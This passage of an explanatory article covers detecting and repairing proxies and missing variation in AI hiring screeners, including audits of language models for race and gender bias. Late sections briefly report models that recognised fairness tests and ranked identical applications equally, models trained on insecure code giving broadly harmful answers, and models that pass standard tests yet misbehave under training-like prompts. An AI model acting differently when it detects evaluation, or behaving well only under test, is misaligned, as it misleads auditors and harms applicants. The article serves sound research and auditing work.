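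US courts are still deciding how far vendors are responsible for their software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from Workday, a large human resources software supplier, discriminated against applicants because of race, age and disability. A federal court in California let parts of the case proceed in 2024, and in 2025 it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated. More recently, a judge was considering whether Workday can be liable under California law, according to HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

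The European Union's AI Act addresses missing variation more directly because it regulates training data as well as outcomes. It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

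Representative data might not be enough, because a vendor could choose random players who matched the applicants perfectly in age, race and education and still not know how any of them would perform in the job. Article 10 also requires providers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. Whether those gaps include the unknown performance of people an employer never hired will depend on how regulators and courts interpret the requirement.

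## How to detect missing variation and the proxies it leaves

A vendor can check its training data for gaps, but an employer that buys the finished software usually can't see that data and has to test the model from outside. Outside tests can show that a model ignores a skill or relies on a proxy, but they seldom show why.

### Counting values in the training data

The cheapest check needs only a spreadsheet. For each feature, count how many training examples have each value. Then count again within each label, within each group of applicants, and for combinations of features that matter to the job. For the software firm with 1,000 programmers, the counts are:

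| | Hired | Not hired |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer, verbs | 250 | 250 |
| Programmer, no verbs | 150 | 350 |
| Non-programmer, verbs | 0 | 0 |
| Non-programmer, no verbs | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are empty, so the firm has no evidence about non-programmers, whatever model it trains.

A feature can vary across the records as a whole and still be constant within one outcome or one group. Suppose ten of the applicants could not program and recruiters rejected all ten, so everyone they hired could program. Logistic regression then has no finite best weight for programming, because a larger weight always fits the records slightly better. The weight it returns depends on the penalty or on when training stops. Or suppose half of the men in the records have a computer science degree, but all 60 women do. The effect of a degree can then be estimated only for men. A model with a single weight for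 degrees will apply that estimate to women too, and the data cannot show whether it is right for them.

A table of correlations shows which pairs of features always move together, but it can miss relationships among three or more. For people who started school at six and have worked ever since they graduated, age equals six plus years of education plus years of experience. Any two of these determine the third, even if no two are strongly correlated. The firm can catch such cases by predicting each feature from all the others. If the others explain 90% of a feature's variation, its variance inflation factor, the measure of overlap from the physics dispute, is 10.

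This check is little use for text, because almost every word fails it when a model has many more terms than résumés to learn from. The firm then has to choose the few features the job depends on and check those.

The firm also has to compare its records with recent applicants to see whether any applicants fall into the gaps. A small sample may miss them. If 1% of applicants can't program, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them.

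The firm can also train a second model to distinguish training rows from new applicants, which may reveal unfamiliar combinations that nobody thought to count. But the model's overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose 2% of applicants can't program and the applicants otherwise resemble the training data. Given one random applicant and one random training row, the second model would pick out the applicant only 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, even if it identifies every non-programmer. The firm should therefore also look at the individual applicants who seem least like the training data.

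### Properties nobody recorded

The software firm might have no programming column, since recording the skill seems pointless when everyone has passed the same coding test. None of the checks so far would then reveal a problem. Similarly, the physics departments' records contained test scores but not letters of recommendation.

To avoid this, the firm can start from the job instead of the columns. It lists what the job requires and checks whether the records contain each requirement and whether it varies. It then lists every step that people passed before they entered the records, such as a referral, a coding test or an interview, and what each step selected for. This might take a hiring manager an afternoon. The lists can still miss requirements so obvious that nobody mentions them, such as the ability to read the language the team works in.

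A column can also fail to measure the property it is named after. If everyone ticks yes to "Can you program?" on the application form, the column is constant even if the skill varies. The model may then give the verbs weight partly because they correlate with that skill. The firm should compare the column with something harder to fake, such as test results, before concluding that everyone could program.

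### Changing one feature at a time

A tester who can submit made-up applications can test a model without its training data by changing a single feature of one application and seeing how the score changes. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation, one of three kinds of stress test they describe. The other two compare a model's performance across subgroups or measure it on data that differ from the training data in a known way. Both require outcomes, which the software firm doesn't have for non-programmers, while a contrastive evaluation requires only a view of how the score should respond to the change.

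In the penalised version of the firm's model, a programmer who writes plainly scores 0.30. Removing the programming skill leaves the score unchanged, and adding the verbs raises it by 0.20. Three queries are therefore enough to show that the model ignores programming and ranks applicants by the verbs.

It helps to choose the required behaviour carefully and write it down before testing. In the version trained by gradient descent from zero, removing programming lowers the score by 0.15. This model would pass a test that required only that the skill raise the score, yet it still ranks the non-programmer with the verbs above the programmer without them. A better requirement is that no non-programmer outranks a programmer because of writing style.

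The edits have to be thorough, because deleting "Python" from a list of skills changes little if the résumé still describes ten years as a Python developer. Changing one feature at a time can also miss effects that appear only in combination, such as when a model gives weight to certain verbs only for programmers. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 20 single changes to each application, 190 pairs of changes and more than a million possible combinations, so the tester has to choose which to try.

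### Why importance scores don't settle the matter

Many machine-learning tools report an importance score for each feature, often by shuffling its column at random and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Shuffling a column of ones changes nothing, so programming has an importance of zero in the software firm's records, even in the version of the model that gives it a weight of 0.25 and ranks everyone sensibly. Handedness in the police example would also score zero, so telling these cases apart requires checking the counts.

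Importance scores may miss a proxy that nobody already suspects, even though the proxy affects the predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with image models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and gave the training images of one category a signal such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other categories. They counted the model as defective if it switched to the category with the signal more than 85% of the time. Sound models switched less than 10% of the time.

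They then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps of the most important pixels, scores for concepts that the user chooses, and lists of the most influential training images. Heat maps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes if the tester already suspected them, but were less effective at revealing the blur. If the tester didn't know what to look for, none of the explanations reliably identified the defective models. Heat maps also highlighted the tag in sound models that did not rely on it.

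In a related study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. Some were warned about possible planted signals. Only people who were warned and saw concept scores rejected the defective model, with a median rating of 2. Without the warning, the median was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none. So the explanations alone made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model, and the lists of training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much.

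*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure of whether explanations can reveal an unknown signal, and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some of them. Words may also be easier to judge than heat maps. A recruiter would probably be alarmed to see "women's" on a list of important terms, but might overlook "executed". A tester who suspects a word can add it to some résumés and see whether the scores change. Adebayo and colleagues used a similar test to find out which of their models were defective.

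### Measuring proxies for a protected trait

Adding "executed" to a résumé shows whether the model rewards the word, but not whether the word stands in for gender. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes whether a feature can stand in for a trait from whether a model uses that feature. For example, a postcode may be strongly correlated with race but have no effect on the score.

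Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, test for both. They break a linear model into components. A component is a sum of the model's weighted features, in which each feature may count fully, partly or not at all. For each component P they calculate two numbers:

association = (correlation between P and the protected trait)²

influence = variance of P / variance of the model's score

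The model uses a proxy if some component exceeds a threshold on both.

Suppose half of the software firm's 1,000 applicants are women, and that 60% of the men and 40% of the women use assertive verbs. The correlation between the verbs and gender is 0.20, and the association is the square of that, 0.04. The influence is 1, because nothing else in the model varies. Yeom and colleagues advise against association thresholds much above 0.05, and this model would pass at 0.05. But if the firm interviewed everyone who used the verbs, women's selection rate would be only 0.67 times men's, which fails the four-fifths rule. An employer should therefore set the association threshold well below 0.05 or check selection rates as well.

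The test can't detect a skill that is constant in the data, because a constant feature has zero variance. Its influence is therefore zero whatever its weight, and its correlation with gender is undefined.

The main advantage of testing combinations of features is that it finds proxies that checking features one by one can miss. Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities, after removing the columns that measured race directly. The single feature most closely tied to racial composition had an association of 0.73 with it. A component that combined 58 of the 90 features had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34 on the model's predictions. They also approximated a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. In that approximation, no component with an association of at least 0.05 had an influence above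 0.03.

Some components the test flags may do little harm. One component of the crime model had 14.5 times the variance of the model's whole score, which is possible only because other features cancelled most of it out. The tester also needs to know each person's protected trait, which many applicants don't state. The method applies only to linear models, so it doesn't cover a screener built on a neural network.

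The result of a proxy test also depends on whose data the tester uses. Tschantz points out that a feature can correlate strongly with a trait in one population and not at all in another, so the right population is the one the model will be used on. There are also so many ways to measure association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any feature a proxy.

### Matched applications

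Large language models can score applications without being trained on the employer's past decisions, in which case there are no training records from the employer to count. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested models with a method that social scientists use on human recruiters, submitting applications that were the same except for signs of race and gender.

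The researchers started with 1,373 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They gave a language model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and it returned a written summary and a hiring score from 1 to 5. They first compared selection rates, as an audit under New York City's law would. With GPT-3.5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants at a cut-off of 5, but White applicants passed more often at a cut-off of 4. The estimates were imprecise, and differences in qualifications could have explained the gaps.

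Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. They changed names, titles and pronouns, replaced the college with one of three similar Texas universities, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. In the resulting 6,408 applications, race and gender varied independently of qualifications, which is never fully true among real applicants.

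The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. According to its *Supplemental Material*, which covers eleven models, hiring rates differed by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the strictest cut-offs. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. They suspect that the gaps came from developers' attempts to correct bias after initial training, but they did not test this.

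Selection rates can differ substantially even when a matched test shows a small gap. On the real applications, almost all eleven models would have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off. Removing names and pronouns from the text given to GPT-3.5 barely changed its ratios, and a simple model could still predict race and gender from what remained. Name swaps miss anything else in an application that is correlated with gender. A screener that rewarded the word "captured" would pass a name-swap test, because both the man's and the woman's versions contain it.

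Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also varied the wording. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five language models to estimate a salary. The male and female versions differed in names, pronouns and word choice, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. Every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

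To separate the effect of names and pronouns from that of descriptive words, researchers gave the male and female versions of 300 résumés the same descriptive words. The male name and pronouns raised the pay estimate in three of four models when the models acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as senior experts. The male-coded words raised it in all four models in both roles. Where the effect of the name and pronouns was detectable, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, so a test that changed only names would have missed much of the difference. The effect of the words is harder to interpret. In one example, the male version was a "technical lead" and the female version a "people manager", and employers might pay those roles differently whoever fills them.

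Audits of this kind often contradict one another. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked each of fourteen models for yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs of applicants. The only model from 2023, a version of GPT-3.5, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Later models either showed no racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 rated women higher in the Texas audit but estimated higher salaries for men in the study by Keita and colleagues. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also gave it different tasks. An employer therefore can't rely on an audit of another model, or of the same model doing another task.

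An audit's design can affect its results as much as the applicants' names do. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models with 40,726 requests to judge applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Candidates listed first in a group of four gained 0.11 places on average, about as much as the largest demographic difference or more. When the applications were identical except for the name, the models ranked everyone equally, and when asked what the request was for, they usually identified it as a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison by placing it among applications of varying quality.

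At one point in the audit, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower under reworded instructions. In that subset, Black names appeared more often on low-scoring applications, so race was correlated with application quality in the auditors' own data. When the auditors compared names on the same applications, the gap almost vanished.

The study's most useful precaution was to plant a bias of known size and check that the audit could find it. The audit recovered 0.48 of a planted difference of 0.50, but could not reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less. Without a check like this, an employer whose audit finds no bias can't tell whether the model is fair or the audit is too insensitive to detect the bias.

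Averages can also hide instability. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly a million résumé summaries written by four language models. When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed much the same, but the evaluative language differed, mostly at the extremes. If a name makes some summaries much more favorable and others much less favorable, the average difference may be close to zero, so testers should also check the largest changes.

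### Where equally good models disagree

A vendor that can retrain its model can also compare retrained copies to find behaviour that its data did not determine. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models with small changes, such as a different random seed, confirmed that the copies did equally well on held-out data, and then gave them stress tests. For example, they trained 50 copies of one image classifier, all with accuracy close to 75.9%. Any behaviour that differs between such copies is underspecified.

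In hiring, the vendor can score new applicants with every copy and measure how much each person's scores differ. This requires no outcomes, so it works on people nobody has interviewed yet. Suppose the software firm trains its model by gradient descent without a penalty, starting each copy with a different weight on programming and zero for everything else. Training still changes the base score and the programming weight by the same amount, so the initial difference between them remains.

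| Starting weight of programming | Final weight | Programmer with verbs | Non-programmer with verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.15 |

The three models give every programmer the same score, but their scores for the non-programmer differ by a full point. This disagreement shows that the records aren't enough to determine which model is right.

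This works only if the copies differ enough. Copies trained with a penalty would all make the same prediction for the non-programmer. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) addresses this by first training several predictors that all fit the training data but differ as much as possible on unlabelled examples from the new setting. It then uses a few labels from that setting to choose among them.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer prediction, used 300 random training sets at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 records, and treated smaller sets as more underspecified. An employer could use the same design to tell a rare feature from an absent one. If the records include a few non-programmers, the models' disagreement about them should shrink by roughly 30% each time the training set doubles in size. If the records include none,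 the disagreement should persist, provided the vendor also varies the starting weights and uses no penalty.

Comparing models on real applicants also works only if the pool includes the people they disagree about. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) studies a related limit mathematically, for a learner that can ask for the correct labels of cases it either picks from a pool or makes up. Under some conditions, reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels from a pool, even an unlimited one, but only about log(1/ε) labels for made-up cases. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly a thousand labels versus ten, ignoring constant factors. Even where informative cases exist, they can be so rare that no pool size chosen in advance is sure to include them. A vendor should therefore add some invented applicants to the real ones, including,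 for each job requirement, some who lack it.

### A sequence of checks for an employer

An employer that is considering a screening tool could go through these checks in order, starting with the cheapest.

1. List what the job requires, and every filter that people in the training data had already passed. Do this before seeing the vendor's results.
2. Ask the vendor what the label was and how many training examples lacked each requirement, separately for each label and group. The vendor can supply these counts without revealing anyone's résumé. If it can't or won't, treat the requirements as untested.
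3. Compare the counts with a few hundred recent applicants. Concentrate on requirements that were nearly constant in training but vary among applicants.
4. Submit pairs of applications that differ in one requirement, and other pairs that differ only in wording or hobbies. Decide beforehand which application should rank higher. Then put a strong application that lacks an essential skill against a plain one that has it.
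5. Swap names and pronouns, and separately swap wording that is more common in one group. Change the order of the candidates, include a planted difference to check that the test works, and look at the extremes as well as the averages. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* recommends comparing combinations of race and gender before a tool goes into wide use, because Black women and Black men can get different results.
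6. If the vendor can retrain the model, ask it to do so from varied starting points and report which applicants' scores change most. Have someone who knows the job read those applications.
7. Once the tool is in use, calculate selection rates for each position, and repeat the made-up applications whenever the vendor updates the model.

None of these checks can show how well applicants without a missing skill would have done the job.

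## What can be done when the missing cases cannot be collected

If the software firm can't collect outcomes for non-programmers, it has to base the weight of programming on an assumption or existing knowledge. No training method or correction for restricted range can estimate that weight from the 1,000 records.

### Deleting the proxy

Deleting the assertive verbs only partly fixes the problem. The model then has only the constant programming column, so with the usual penalty it gives everyone 0.40, the overall hiring rate. Non-programmers now tie with programmers instead of outranking them.

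Deleting a feature can also make the model worse. Suppose the second feature is a link to the applicant's published code, with the same hiring rates of 50% and 30%, and that non-programmers never have one. If the model uses the link, non-programmers all score 0.30 and half of the programmers score 0.50. If the link is deleted, everyone scores 0.40, and the firm loses its only means of screening out people who can't program.

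In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) work out when this happens in linear models. Their smallest example resembles the one in the Stanford AI Lab post, but has only two core features, each with a true weight of 2. A spurious feature equals the first core feature plus α times the second. In the single training example, the first core feature is 1 and the second is 0, so the spurious feature is 1 and the outcome is 2.

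When the spurious feature is included, training puts a weight of 1 on it and 1 on the first core feature, which in effect gives the second core feature a weight of α. Deleting the spurious feature changes that weight to 0, because the smallest weights that fit the training data are then 2 on the first core feature and 0 on the second. The true weight of the second feature is 2, so deletion raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. For a person with a 1 on the second feature, deletion raises the squared error from 1 to 4 if α is 3, but lowers it from 16 to 4 if α is −2.

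The general condition comes down to two numbers. Let w be the weight the proxy gets in training, and w* the weight at which it would best make up for the features that never varied, among the people the model will score. Deletion raises the error when

0 < w/w* < 2

In the example, w is 1 and w* is 2/α. A firm can get w from its model, but w* depends on the features missing from its records. w* also depends on who applies, so deleting the proxy can help one group and hurt another. Khani and Liang prove that deletion can still help or hurt even when the training data is balanced so that the proxy no longer predicts the outcome.

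Deleting one proxy can also increase a model's reliance on another, as may have happened when Amazon edited out particular terms. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, two spurious features each have a weight of 2/3, and deleting one raises the other's weight to 1.

Khani and Liang then tested deletion on the celebrity photographs, using only 1,000 labelled ones. Deleting the earrings column lowered overall accuracy in predicting lipstick by one percentage point, but accuracy within individual groups changed much more.

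| Group | Share of photographs | Column kept | Column deleted | Deleted, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

The overall loss depends on the mix of people in the test. If the four groups had been the same size, so that earrings no longer predicted lipstick, deletion would have raised the average accuracy from 73% to 78%.

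Deletion also lowered accuracy by about one point in a test of detecting toxic comments, where the deleted features were words such as "gay". Among comments containing that word, accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 on harmless ones. Some of that fall may not reflect real mistakes, because labellers had marked some comments as toxic just for calling a user gay.

Only the linear example proves that missing variation can make deletion harmful. In the experiments, deletion may also have done harm by removing information that the model could not get elsewhere. But in a third test, on pairs of handwritten digits, deletion did less harm as the researchers added training data, as we would expect if gaps in the data were part of the cause.

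### Keeping the proxy's information without the proxy

The last column of the table comes from a method called self-training. A first model, which uses the proxy, predicts outcomes for a large number of unlabelled examples. A second model then trains on the labelled examples and these predictions, but without the proxy. In the linear case, the second model makes the same predictions as the first. With the celebrities, it recovered about 0.7 of the lost percentage point without using the earrings column.

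The software firm could use its new applicants as the unlabelled examples. Suppose some of them are non-programmers, and half of the programmers have the link to published code. The first model's predictions then average 0.40 for programmers and 0.30 for non-programmers, so the second model gives programming a weight of 0.10, even though the firm has no outcomes for non-programmers.

The same procedure can go badly wrong with the assertive verbs. If 80% of the non-programmers use them, perhaps because many work in marketing, the first model's predictions for non-programmers average 0.46. Self-training then gives programming a weight of −0.06, because it turns the first model's guess about unfamiliar people into a weight without checking whether the guess is right.

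### Setting the weight by hand

The simplest repair is to use the firm's existing knowledge that the job requires programming. The firm can reject applicants who fail a coding test before the model scores anyone, or it can set the programming weight, b, by hand. Any weight above 0.20 works, because it ranks every programmer above every non-programmer. Requiring only that programming not lower the score would be too weak, because a weight of zero meets that requirement.

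The expert's choice doesn't affect accuracy on held-out records, so those records can't reveal a bad one.

A softer version uses a penalty that pulls the weight towards the expert's value rather than towards zero. If nobody in the data lacks the skill, the weight stays at the expert's value. If ten of the 1,000 applicants lack it, a penalty of strength 10 gives the expert and the data about equal influence. An expert's value of 0.50 and an estimate of 0.25 from the data would then produce a weight of about 0.38, and more non-programmers would move it closer to the data's estimate.

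A strict rule doesn't correct itself in this way, because it excludes the people whose results could show that it was wrong. The next training set will have the same gap unless the firm deliberately accepts some of them.

The firm can also express its knowledge as invented examples. If it adds 200 made-up non-programmers, half of them with the verbs, and labels them all as rejected, the weight of programming becomes 0.40 and the weight of the verbs falls from 0.20 to about 0.17, because the made-up labels assume that the verbs do nothing for a non-programmer. Each invented case depends on assumptions like this one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared repairs for image classifiers. The most consistently effective was a related technique, which added altered copies of training images to break the link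 between the misleading feature and the label.

The main danger of setting weights by hand is adding a false requirement. Suppose all 1,000 applicants also had computer science degrees. The degree column would be as constant as the programming column, so the records would offer no basis for treating them differently. But programming is the job itself, while a degree is only a sign that someone can probably do it. A manager who requires both will reject every self-taught programmer, and the firm's records will never show how well those people would have done the job. If 60% of the men who apply have the degree and 45% of the women do, requiring it also selects women at 0.75 times the men's rate, which fails the four-fifths rule.

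Before adding such a requirement, the firm should look for people outside its own records who do the job without it, for example at a competitor that doesn't ask for degrees.

### Scoring applications on job-related criteria

A person can set a feature's weight by hand only if the feature has its own column, and a résumé is just text. Software often converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed by a language model. No single number represents programming, and together the numbers also capture writing style and signs of gender.

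Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, replace that list with scores on criteria chosen by experts. They developed 396 criteria with the admissions staff of a master's programme in public policy. Most were transcript details, such as grades in particular subjects, and the rest came from essays, résumés and letters of recommendation. A language model scored each application on the criteria, and a penalised linear model then learned a weight for each criterion.

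The researchers used 1,112 applications from the 2025–2026 admissions round. Admissions officers had scored these from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17, and the researchers treated the scores as correct. They then added a known bias, raising men's scores and lowering women's by up to 2.5 points on average. They trained each model on the biased scores and counted its top 20% of applicants as admitted.

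With ordinary embeddings, the share of women admitted fell almost to zero at the strongest bias, and the quality of the class, judged by the original scores, also fell. The models that used the criteria admitted the most gender-balanced and highest-scoring classes at every level of bias. Changing an application's apparent gender had almost no effect on these models' predictions.

The difference comes largely from how much each representation reveals about gender. A model trying to detect gender from the ordinary embeddings scored 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. It still scored 0.81 after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs, but only 0.62 when it used the criteria.

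An employer that compared these models on held-out data, as is usual, could easily pick the wrong one, because the held-out labels would be biased too. The models with ordinary embeddings predicted the biased labels better, while those with the criteria predicted the original scores better.

Recording the right criteria can also reduce a model's reliance on a proxy. Even before Isley and colleagues added any bias, the model with ordinary embeddings scored the male version of an application about 0.64 points lower than the female version, although that estimate is imprecise. The officers' own scores showed no significant gender gap among applicants who were alike on the criteria. Isley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model was using gender as a proxy for qualifications the embeddings had missed, and suggest that something similar could explain Amazon's penalty for the word "women's".

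None of this gives a weight to a constant feature. The study biased the labels and did not hold any feature constant. A criterion that every past applicant meets would still get a weight of zero, but counting the scores would now show that no applicant failed it, and an expert could set the weight for that column.

The criteria also can't prevent a biased label from distorting the weight of a legitimate feature, and swapping names and pronouns would not expose the distortion. When the researchers instead gave an advantage to economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men, the models with the criteria still admitted more women than those with ordinary embeddings. But the quality of the classes they admitted fell as the advantage grew, and eventually dropped below that of the other models' classes.

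The method also depends on the language model scoring fairly. Its scores on most criteria were nearly the same for male and female versions of an application, but on some they differed detectably. The researchers did not repeat the scoring with another model.

### Blocking a concept during training

An employer that trains a language model directly on résumés cannot remove a proxy by deleting a column, because the text has no columns. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) introduces concept ablation fine-tuning, which instead removes unwanted concepts from the model's internal representations during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task.

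As a language model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, h. Some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists. A researcher breaks the model's activity down into directions, reads the texts that activate each one most strongly, and picks out the unwanted ones. During fine-tuning, the method then replaces h with

h − (h·v)v

where v is an unwanted direction of length 1. This removes the part of h that lies along v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), for example, the result is (0, 4). Training can't reward the model for using the concept, so it has to fit the examples in some other way.

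Casademunt and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In one, they trained a model to write insecure code, which tends to make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. Ablation cut the harmful answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. The other two tasks were multiple-choice problems in which a wrong rule fitted the training examples as well as the right one. In an earlier version of the work, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, the method completely removed a misleading correlation with gender, but it succeeded in only 10 of 16 cases where each prompt contained two questions and the model had to learn which one to answer.

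The method depends on someone recognising the unwanted concept. A reviewer might notice a direction for gender but see nothing wrong with one for confident writing. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that removing a concept does damage if the model needs it for the task itself.

Their alternative doesn't need anyone to name the concept. They fine-tune the model once and find the strongest single pattern in how its weights changed. Then they discard that model and fine-tune the original again, removing the pattern from every update. This prevents training from adding to the model's use of the pattern but preserves what the model had already learned. In a model trained on insecure code, the method eliminated the harmful answers and kept 98% of the gain on the coding task. In another model, trained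 on financial advice from a right-leaning set of Reddit posts, it more than halved the resulting drift in the model's political views.

This assumes the unwanted pattern is stronger and more uniform than the task. In hiring, the strongest pattern might well be a real qualification that recruiters consistently rewarded. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the pattern before removing it, so someone still has to judge whether the model should use it.

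Inoculation prompting is a simpler method that doesn't require access to the model's internals. The trainer describes the unwanted pattern in the instructions that accompany each training example, then leaves the description out when using the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were always both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions said that the model always speaks Spanish, it later answered in English, often in capitals. The examples never showed one trait without the other, so only the instruction distinguished them.

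Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on restaurant reviews in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate study with the same main title. Reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 in the training data, and all others had 0 to 2. Telling the model about this pattern during training prevented most of the loss in accuracy when the pattern was reversed. Naming the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

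Standard tests can also miss an unwanted pattern that remains after training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that models trained this way can behave well in such tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data or the instruction used in training. An employer would have to test its screener with prompts like those.

Blocking the verbs would not teach a language model how much weight to give programming, just as deleting them did not teach the linear model. But a language model has already learned from pretraining a lot about what programmers do, and it may use that knowledge if it can't rely on the verbs. None of these studies tested whether this happens in hiring.

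### How to find out that an assumption is wrong

| Method | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the proxy | The proxy says nothing useful about the constant feature | Applicants who lack the skill move up the ranking |
| Self-training | The proxy means the same among new applicants as among old ones | A required skill gets a low or negative weight |
| Strict rule | Nobody can do the job without the requirement | Someone without it does the job well |
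| Expert's weight | The expert has the direction and rough size right | Results from another employer where the skill varies |
| Scores on criteria | The criteria cover what matters, and the labels reward them fairly | Experts reject a ranking for reasons the criteria leave out, or good workers score badly |
| Concept ablation | Someone has found the unwanted concept, and the job doesn't need it | Scores still change with the proxy, or the model gets worse at judging real skills |
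| Inoculation prompting | Someone can describe the unwanted pattern | The pattern returns under prompts like those in training |

The firm can run several of these checks, including those for deletion and self-training, with made-up applications. The checks show whether a repair changed the ranking as intended, but they would not catch a false requirement, because the people who added it would also decide which ranking was correct.

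Real exceptions are better evidence, but a handful may not be enough to choose between repairs. Delzer and Bender found that when few examples go against the misleading pattern, choosing and tuning a model become unreliable. Many of the methods they compared also need labels identifying those examples, and an automated tool for finding them worked poorly when the groups were very unequal.

A strict rule is the easiest assumption to refute. If 30% of people without a degree could do the job, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five would succeed, and one success is enough to show that the degree isn't essential. Checking the size of a weight takes far more people. The firm would need results for more than 100 non-programmers to tell a weight of 0.25 from one of 0.15 with reasonable confidence.
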